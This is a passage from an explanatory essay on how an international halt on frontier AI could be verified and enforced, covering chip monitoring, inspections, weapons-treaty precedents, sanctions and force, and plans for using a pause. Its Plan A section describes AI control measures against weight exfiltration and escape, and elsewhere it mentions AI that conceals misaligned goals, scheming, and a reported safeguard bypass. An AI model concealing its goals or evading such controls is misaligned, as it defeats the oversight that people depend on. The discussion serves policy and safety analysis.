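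The sixfold figure is poorly supported. The group says that most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now, which only the companies can measure. The estimate also assumes that research depends heavily on compute. Scher (2026), who led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody has publicly established how much it does. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Other work suggests that compute matters more, because some of the most important methods show their value only in large experiments, and many ideas that succeed on a small scale fail on a large one.

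A hidden project can also learn from published methods and leaked secrets, even if it can't get new chips, and a stolen model would save it years of work. The AI Futures Project treats preventing theft as an open problem, and its scenario depends on both governments eventually agreeing that they have solved it.

### Watching the declared sites

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors need to know how the chips are being used. Most of the plans would let companies keep running existing models (*inference*) but not train stronger ones. Inspectors would have constant physical access, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic.

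Network traffic is useful to inspectors because training needs far more of it than inference. A chip running a chatbot sends out text, while chips that train a large model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, a rack could still send more than a million words a second, but an update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. An ordinary training run needs many thousands of updates. The limit gets weaker as researchers find ways to train with less communication, which is one reason MIRI's draft restricts that research.

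Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the work. The site would record the inputs and outputs of each computation, and a separate computer would repeat a few to see whether the results match. If it repeats one in every thousand, a single false computation will almost certainly go unnoticed, but if there are 5,000, the chance of missing all of them is below 1%. Training takes so much computing that a small sample should be enough to expose hidden training.

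For this to work, both the company and the inspectors have to trust the computer that does the checking. If it belongs to the inspectors, it might leak the company's methods or its customers' conversations. If it belongs to the company, the inspectors can't be sure what it is running. In principle, cryptographers can solve this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about it. But for large AI models, producing one currently takes vastly more computing than the work it checks.

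If all else fails, inspectors can switch the chips off and make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared sites a solvable problem even in the worst case, because one operator can cut the power to a whole building. A shutdown would be very disruptive, because hospitals, banks and millions of companies would lose the AI services those chips provide. With good monitoring, people could keep using old models during a halt on new ones.

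### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked at what cluster size each kind of check would stop working, which they call the *enforcement breaking point*. They sort the checks by purpose: keeping new chips out of the wrong hands, stopping violations at declared sites, and finding hidden sites. As the limit on cluster size falls, the search for hidden sites breaks down first. Checks on new chips and declared sites can keep working because inspectors already know those chips exist.

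Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, as much as a small town, and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling much like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 has no distinctive outward sign. Electricity records don't easily distinguish a site with 100 either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

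The table lists these findings with the time a cluster of each size would need for two training runs, assuming about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per H100. The smaller run is the limit in MIRI's draft, and the larger is about the maximum Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

| H100-equivalents | Could outsiders find it, if nobody tried to hide it? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
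|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Much harder | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Probably not | 4 months | 32 years |

MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. To find clusters too small for satellites to detect, a government would depend on sales records and informants. A serious attempt to match the models of 2026 in secret would need either a cluster close to the size satellites can detect or a long time.

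That edge matters more each year. Work that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today will need 10,000 in about 25 months if methods improve threefold a year, or in about 15 months if they improve sixfold. A ban on research would slow these improvements.

All this assumes the owner is honest or careless. If a state hid a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their rough upper bound is the million or so chips that nobody can trace.

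They acknowledge weaknesses in the 10,000 figure. It comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. They also left out legal and commercial obstacles, which might stop inspections well before technical limits do, and didn't ask how the United States and China would check each other's policing.

One encouraging point they make is that inspectors who can track every new chip only have to find the ones already hidden when the agreement begins. A hidden site couldn't buy replacements, so its chips would wear out while inspectors searched for it.

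### Watching researchers

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips, because an experiment on eight H100s is, in Scher's view, effectively undetectable. Scher lists 28 measures and considers three kinds of cheat: a secret state project with its own data centre, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics who think the ban is wrong.

Known companies are the easiest to watch. They would declare themselves, register research plans, and keep records for inspectors. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Employees from different departments might also regularly sign statements that no banned work was taking place. Scher thinks such statements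 are cheap but would achieve little against a skilled cheat.

To find secret projects, Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and ordinary spying. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could copy this and add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search buildings with a warrant from an international judge. Any of these methods could fail if a project's members were few and loyal, or feared what their government would do to them.

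Inspectors could also catch cheating at large declared sites, because someone who found a better method on a few hidden chips would probably want a large cluster to use it. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run there, they could look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This would keep a secret discovery away from most of the world's computing power, although not from a hidden data centre.

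A law would deter many people even without inspections. Scher guesses that if the research were illegal, worldwide effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

Using AI to do AI research would undermine much of this. A project that runs on copies of a model might need only a handful of people, so far fewer could reveal it than if it needed hundreds of scientists. Scher expects AI to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Detection would then depend almost entirely on finding the chips. Monitoring an AI's work raises fewer objections than monitoring a person's, but inspectors can only do it on chips they know about.

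Scher also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression. Inspectors with access to a laboratory's messages to look for banned AI work could also read them for other reasons.

### What exists today

The oldest tools are the readiest, and the ones that would let companies keep using their chips under inspection are the least developed.

| Tool | State of development in 2026 |
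|---|---|
| Whistleblower schemes, interviews, spying | Ready to use |
| Counting chips at factories | Feasible, if the host countries agree |
| Satellite searches | Work for large sites |
| Switching chips off and checking that they stay off | Feasible, but very costly |
| Automatic review of research code | Similar tools exist for finding bugs, and nobody knows how well they would resist deception |
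| Confirming that chips are not training a model, without exposing secrets | Early versions only |
| Proving which data a company used to train a model | Still a research problem |
| Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Not possible |
| Reliable lie detectors | Do not exist |

Alexander reports that the monitoring equipment for declared sites would take one or two years to get ready. But Friedman writes that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist, and important work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Both could be right if governments started funding the work, since most of it is engineering that few people have tried.

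Better lie detectors would improve verification most. The AI Futures Project hopes they would let officials prove that they know of no secret project. The CIA and the National Security Agency already screen their staff with polygraphs, but scientists have not shown that this screening is reliable. The AI Futures Project also worries about one government controlling the technology, and wants researchers to develop it in the open.

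### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Governments have been checking one another's weapons programmes for decades, with mixed results. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is turning their material into bombs. Each country declares its material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice if a country diverts about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the uranium isotope used in weapons, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

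This works well at declared sites. In 1992 the IAEA's chemical analysis showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. Secret sites have been the weak point. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large covert weapons programme, some of it at the same complex where the agency regularly checked declared material. The agency then asked countries to accept wider inspections, including at undeclared sites, but they can refuse. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, not inspectors, revealed Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz.

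The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further. Members must declare their weapons and the factories that could make them, and inspectors have verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Cheating has happened anyway. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

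The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, secretly expanded its germ weapons programme while a member. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

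In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

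The Soviet case is the most worrying precedent for AI because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, just as a data centre that runs chatbots looks like one that trains them. The case also supports Scher's emphasis on human sources, but it took 14 years for one to come forward, even though the programme had far more staff than a covert AI project would need.

Large AI clusters are more like nuclear plants, because they need rare equipment from a few suppliers and are hard to hide. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has hardly changed since the early years of nuclear weapons, while the compute needed for a given AI ability falls severalfold each year. So even if chip inspections began with the IAEA's strengths, they would gradually acquire the weaknesses of the biological treaty.

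The United States could tolerate those weaknesses in 1975 because it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, after deciding it didn't need them. A government that thought its rival might be secretly building a superintelligence would find the same uncertainty much harder to accept.

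## What happens to violators, and how long a ban could last

Finding a violation helps only if someone can stop it. Inside its own borders, a government can use courts, police and export rules. Against another state, it can use sanctions, sabotage and finally military force, each more dangerous than the last. A ban also has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, although the temptation to break it may grow every year.

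### Switching off a model

The British and American bills would threaten offenders with long prison sentences, but prosecutions take years. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could act much faster with existing powers.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest and strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

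The two sides disagreed about the reason, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

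Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on export control law. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is unclear whether the law reaches that far, because people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and the United States has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that.

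The government soon relented, letting Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations on June 26 and lifting the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing.

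Supporters of a halt can take some encouragement from a leading company obeying a drastic order the same day, even though it thought the order was wrong. But the order only stopped people from using the models. Anthropic kept the weights, and the letter, as the company described it, did not forbid training a successor.

The government also acted without a published standard and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes repeated policy reversals and notes that the ban shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. If Washington enforced a halt this way, Beijing could reasonably suspect it of punishing some companies and sparing others.

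### Sanctions

Under the MIRI draft, a member state that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation. The accused must give one within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, an executive council can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

The council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself. Any short-notice inspection would also need the council's unanimous agreement. The procedure could work well against a smaller country, but it would help little if the United States or China accused the other.

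North Korea shows how much pressure a determined government can withstand. In 1985 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1993, when the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. It left in January 2003, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice remained. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. The council tightened them several times, but North Korea kept building bombs and, according to Yudkowsky, now has about 50.

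Sanctions had more effect on Iran, which wanted to sell oil and use foreign banks. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and other countries lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

A trade ban could hinder an AI project as well as punish the country behind it. North Korea mined its own uranium and built its own reactor, but a country that has to import its AI chips could not replace them so easily.

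### Sabotage and bombing

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Yudkowsky argues that without the attack Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the attack probably also made Iraq's later efforts to get them harder to detect. Osirak had been open to international inspectors, but afterwards Iraq began a much larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. That war and the years of intrusive inspections that followed ended the programme.

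Stuxnet was a computer worm, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within about a year. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States also attacked, partly to disable an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Fifteen years of sabotage, sanctions and diplomacy had delayed Iran's programme but not ended it.

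Large data centres would be easier targets than Fordow because they need a great deal of power and cooling. Their owners would also struggle to replace the chips if inspectors were watching chip factories, so an attack might set an AI project back further than the attack on Osirak set back Iraq's nuclear programme. But a model with a trillion weights can fit on a cheap hard drive. A government that expected an attack would keep copies elsewhere, and would have good reason to hide its next data centre or put it underground.

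### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would write the use of force into the treaty. Under Article XII, a member could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that anyone, including a country outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. Such actions could include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and bombing data centres. The draft sets conditions:

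- Force is a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency.
- The attacker limits harm to civilians as far as it can.
- It publishes what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
- It may not annex territory or overthrow a government.
- Other members do not retaliate, and the executive council reviews the action.

Scher and colleagues think governments that understood the danger would attack with or without a treaty. Writing the rules down makes the threat clearer to anyone tempted to cheat and gives other members grounds to object if a state goes too far.

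Lawyers would object to the clause about outsiders, because treaties normally bind only the countries that join them. The draft appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a data centre under construction isn't an armed attack. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a 2023 essay by Yudkowsky, knew of no treaty that permitted force against a non-member that had not attacked first, and pointed out that the strike on Osirak was unlawful and so set no legal precedent. The Security Council unanimously condemned that strike. Yudkowsky accepts that an alliance threatening outsiders like this would be extraordinary, but thinks the danger is also extraordinary.

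The phrase "credible evidence" worries me less as law than as practice.

The attacking state would judge the evidence first, and the council would review it only afterwards. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had, even though they had far more experience looking for chemical and nuclear weapons than anyone has looking for secret AI projects.

### Yudkowsky's call for force

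Yudkowsky made the best-known case for military enforcement in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published in March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

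He meant conventional weapons, though some critics took this as a call for nuclear strikes. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the target. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he compares the threat to tax law. People know they can avoid prison by paying their taxes, and a government could likewise avoid an air strike by not building the data centre. He wants the threat stated bluntly because wars often start when leaders misread vague warnings, as Hitler may have misread Britain's over Poland in 1939. He also rejects violence by individuals, partly because it couldn't work. If one company closed, others would buy the chips.

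Much of the opposition comes from people who think the danger is smaller. One reader of the TIME essay put the risk of ruin at about 1%, and feared "GPU imperialism" and a great many deaths from delayed medical progress. A blunt threat may also fail to persuade a leader who thinks superintelligence is harmless. That leader may see the ban as a way for rich countries to keep a valuable technology to themselves, and may defy it to test whether the threat is real.

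### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals even without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, no state would make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

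MAIM relies on the fear that rivals already have of one another, so it needs no trust or inspectors. But under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, based on guesses about what is happening inside a guarded building. No obvious line separates a bid for dominance from ordinary progress, so a state might act too early and start a war over a routine project, or wait too long and lose.

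MAIM also gives each side a reason to scatter and bury its data centres, which would make any later inspections harder. It restrains only a state that tries to get ahead alone, so rivals could still advance side by side until both had superintelligence. That is no safer if superintelligence endangers everyone regardless of who builds it. An agreed limit on training would at least let each side know what the other regards as a provocation, so MAIM looks more useful as a backstop to a treaty than as a replacement.

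### Nuclear-armed states

All of these threats are weaker against a country that can answer with nuclear weapons. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* considers the hardest case among small countries, in which North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. Yudkowsky proposes that diplomats explain that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons if it stays open. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since it would not survive the war. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* similarly argues that even a leader who disagreed with a coalition of major powers about AI probably wouldn't want to test them.

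The historical record is mixed. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 and decided against it. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, even though North Korea had not yet tested a bomb. But Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's long-range bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

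Whether a strike is worth the risk depends on the chance of war and the danger from the data centre. A strike with a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people would cause ten million expected deaths. If it completely removed the danger from the data centre, it would save lives on average when that danger was more than a 1-in-800 chance of killing all eight billion of us. Yudkowsky's estimate is far above that threshold, and LeCun's, under 0.01%, is far below it. If the strike only delayed the danger by a year, the threshold would be higher.

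If the United States or China attacked the other's data centres, the chance of war would be much greater than 1%, and the country attacked could respond in kind. The more realistic penalty for cheating is that the other side stops restraining itself too, which works only if it discovers the cheating in time.

### Why time runs out

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The follower can restart in secret, and Gan models how much time the leader has to notice and restart before the follower overtakes it.

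The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. The second is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, not six. If both processes kept a constant rate, the catch-up time would be

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by picking up methods, and *u* is the ratio of its initial speed from picking up methods to its speed from its own research. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up imply that *δ* is about 0.13 and *u* about 3.9.

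Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore does research twice as fast, which halves *u* and cuts the catch-up time to about 8 months. Waiting two years cuts it to about 5 months. Gan's full model, in which AI also speeds up research, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. After two years, the leader has less than half as long to respond, even though the gap between the countries' AI has not changed.

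Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If *q* is the chance that the other side finds out in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which is no better than restraint once *q* reaches about 32%. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be very good, but inspectors have to reach that 32% within the catch-up time, so they must work harder as it shrinks. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from restraint over a race. At Gan's price for monitoring, enough monitoring costs more than that once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

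| Change to the main example | Cooperation can last until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

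Matched safety research helps because it makes restraint safer, and therefore more valuable, without making cheating any safer. The model stops applying at 31.8 because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and beyond 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the price of monitoring and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of the future. The speed of AI progress and the 75% chance of catastrophe without a slowdown come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. When Gan also uses that scenario's risks in the game, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

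The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, and the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after its planned restart. The game also covers only one round of decisions, while countries that expected to renew an agreement many times might have more reason to keep it.

The general finding that the time to respond shrinks depends less on these choices, but it assumes that the cheater's computing power keeps growing. If inspectors kept every new chip at declared sites, a hidden project would have only the chips it started with. The larger danger would then be that a government expels the inspectors and takes over the declared sites.

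### If the agreement collapses

The MIRI draft has no end date, but Article XV lets a country leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests". During those months it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and after leaving it would still be subject to Article XII. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce, and cite North Korea. A government that thought its supreme interests required powerful AI would be unlikely to give up the means of building it.

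They suggest stronger measures. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, make chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. These would make a sudden exit much less attractive. But a kill switch would also let a rival shut down a country's AI services during an unrelated crisis. Scher and colleagues also expect secure controls built into chips to take two to five years to develop.

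Rivals have previously resumed an arms race after a long agreement. Five powers agreed to limit their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan gave notice in 1934, the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship in history. Building it from scratch took four years.

After a pause, an AI race might resume at a much faster pace. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has warned that states could immediately race using the chips they had stockpiled during the pause. In Gan's model, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field takes 18 months at full speed. After a one-year pause in which chips kept accumulating, it would take about 11 months, after two years 6.5, and after three years about 3.6. People would have much less time to notice and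 correct problems.

The pause would still have given researchers time to work on safety. Gan estimates that a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, assuming both sides comply throughout. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, so the stockpile might grow more slowly than Gan assumes.

Governments could also limit the chip stockpile directly. The MIRI draft lets chip factories keep operating if inspectors can track their output. A stricter treaty could cap production at the number needed to replace worn-out chips, which would stop the clock in Gan's model. The most drastic version would close the factories, destroy the machines that print the finest circuits, and scrap many existing chips. Because so few companies can make these chips and machines, rebuilding the industry would take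 years and be hard to hide.

Dismantling it would be very expensive for other industries as well as AI companies, since the same factories make processors for phones and computers. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose some of their most valuable businesses. Dismantling it would also make hidden chips more important. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.05% of a world stock of 200 million, but 10% of a stock of one million. In the second case, its owner might be years ahead of everyone else if the agreement failed.

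A cap at replacement level avoids that problem because it leaves the declared stock large enough to outweigh a hidden one. But it also leaves enough chips for a very fast race if the ban collapses, so the cap would have to start early. If computing power doubles every six months, each year's delay in agreeing on the cap quadruples the stock available for that race.

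## What a halt would be for

Most people who want a halt want it to be temporary. MIRI believes that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, because an aligned one could do an enormous amount of good. How long a halt should last depends on how people would use the time, and supporters have very different plans.

| Plan | Who would solve alignment | Likely length |
|---|---|---|
| Research at present ability | People, with today's AI to study | Unknown, perhaps generations |
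| Plan A | People working with AI as able as top human experts | 11 years |
| Smarter humans first | Enhanced people, unless they become the superintelligence themselves | Several decades |

### Research by people as they are

The simplest plan is to stop training stronger models and let researchers study the ones that exist. But in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. The worst failures may be hidden, because an AI that knows its goals differ from its makers' can conceal this until it no longer needs to. Yudkowsky doubts that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough, because he thinks today's institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus work.

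A critic of MIRI's pessimism replied that hardly anyone has tried to solve alignment, guessing that only 10 to 20 people have attempted original approaches and that many of them share the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, until Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary. Alignment might also look hopeless until someone drops a wrong assumption. Soares himself doesn't think alignment is much harder than other sciences. He worries that few people work on the hard parts, and that humanity may not survive its early mistakes.

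A halt would help with both of Soares's worries, but it would stop researchers from testing their ideas on more capable AI. The next plan is meant to avoid that problem.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario describes a slowdown with several stages. Without it, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

- **2029:** The United States and China agree to avoid a race and pause the training of stronger models.
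- **2030 to about 2035:** Companies resume training under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise together. They publish their AI research so that outsiders can check it and rivals can catch up.
- **About 2035 to 2040:** Everyone pauses at the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment.
- **2040:** If researchers are confident that they have solved alignment, work on superintelligence begins.

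The researchers would need useful work from AIs before they knew whether to trust them. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the plan relies on *control*, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it wants to. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and guards would search visitors for USB drives. Under strict conditions, researchers would also train some AIs to be misaligned and test whether they could escape. Nobody expects these measures to hold a superintelligence, so the plan stops at expert-level AI.

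Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks they might solve alignment in a few years if they were honest. The plan would also let researchers get more done before a possible breakdown. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, puts the chance that such a deal would collapse or lose much of its force within five years at roughly 35–40%, with large uncertainty. If it collapsed after three years, researchers would already have had a great deal of help from better AI, which they would not get under a full halt.

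The authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

Soares disagrees, although he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), he predicts that humans working with AIs would converge on wrong answers. Even if the right answer was that nobody could safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, he expects people would push ahead. He still sees some value in trying, since it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

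The authors' best hope of avoiding wrong answers is a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove things about. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so humans could verify work they couldn't have done themselves. But someone would still have to decide what to prove, and a valid proof that an AI satisfies a bad definition of "aligned" would be of little use.

Plan A would also be hard for regulators to apply. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader imagines an Indian company publishing a method that seems only to make its chatbot smoother. Academics suspect that it also makes the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. A later test gives weak evidence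 that models trained with it are more inclined to scheme, and the US president would have to threaten other countries over a score on a test few people understand. A ban on all new training would be much easier to apply.

### Smarter humans first

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for an indefinite halt that lasts at least a few years. Its versions differ in what has to happen before work resumes. Thomas Larsen, in *Plan A*, lists alignment progress, lie detectors, human uploads and intelligence enhancement as possible conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the last two. MIRI set out their position in early 2024, when it made policy and public communication a higher priority than its own research:

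1. At its current level of ability, humanity is very unlikely to align superintelligence before somebody builds it.
2. A halt would give researchers more time, but officials would find it hard to tell when it was safe to go on.
3. Enhancing human intelligence is much less risky, and it is much easier to tell whether it has worked.
4. Humanity should therefore halt AI, make some people smarter, for example by uploading them, and leave alignment to them.

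The third premise is the most distinctive. An official can see whether an enhanced mathematician solves problems no one else could, and a failed treatment harms the people who received it. But a deceptive superintelligence might pass the same safety tests as an aligned one, and it could then kill everyone. Enhancement could also bring some of the benefits people want from AI, such as faster science and better protection against other catastrophes.

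Yudkowsky's complaint about bogus research strengthens the argument. If nobody can judge alignment work, extra decades and money might produce mostly worthless papers. Smarter people could help by recognising good ideas as well as by having them. One supporter, discussing the scenario, asked readers to imagine everyone's IQ falling by three standard deviations, or 45 points. Such a world would probably never notice that superintelligence was dangerous, even if it eventually built one. Our own world may be missing something that would be obvious to people with IQs 45 points higher.

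In one version of the plan, enhanced people work out how to align an AI, and others then build it. This might need only a few thousand very able researchers. But if ordinary people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can't check the enhanced researchers' answer either, and would have to trust it because those researchers had been right about other things. A record of solving hard problems in mathematics or engineering would be good evidence of competence, but weaker evidence of honesty.

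In the other version, enhanced people become the superintelligence. The supporter quoted above suggests uploading some wise and intelligent people, running them at high speed, and trusting them to improve themselves until they can prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Others could be uploaded later. Nobody would have to give a machine human values, because the uploads would start with them. But the public would be giving a few minds enormous power, and the values of those minds would have to survive the changes they made to themselves. A safer variation would be to upload many different people and enhance them slowly, so that none got far ahead.

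These versions need halts of different lengths. If enhanced people only do research, the ban on AI can end when they succeed, but if they become the superintelligence, the ban on other AI might never need to end.

### Objections to waiting for smarter humans

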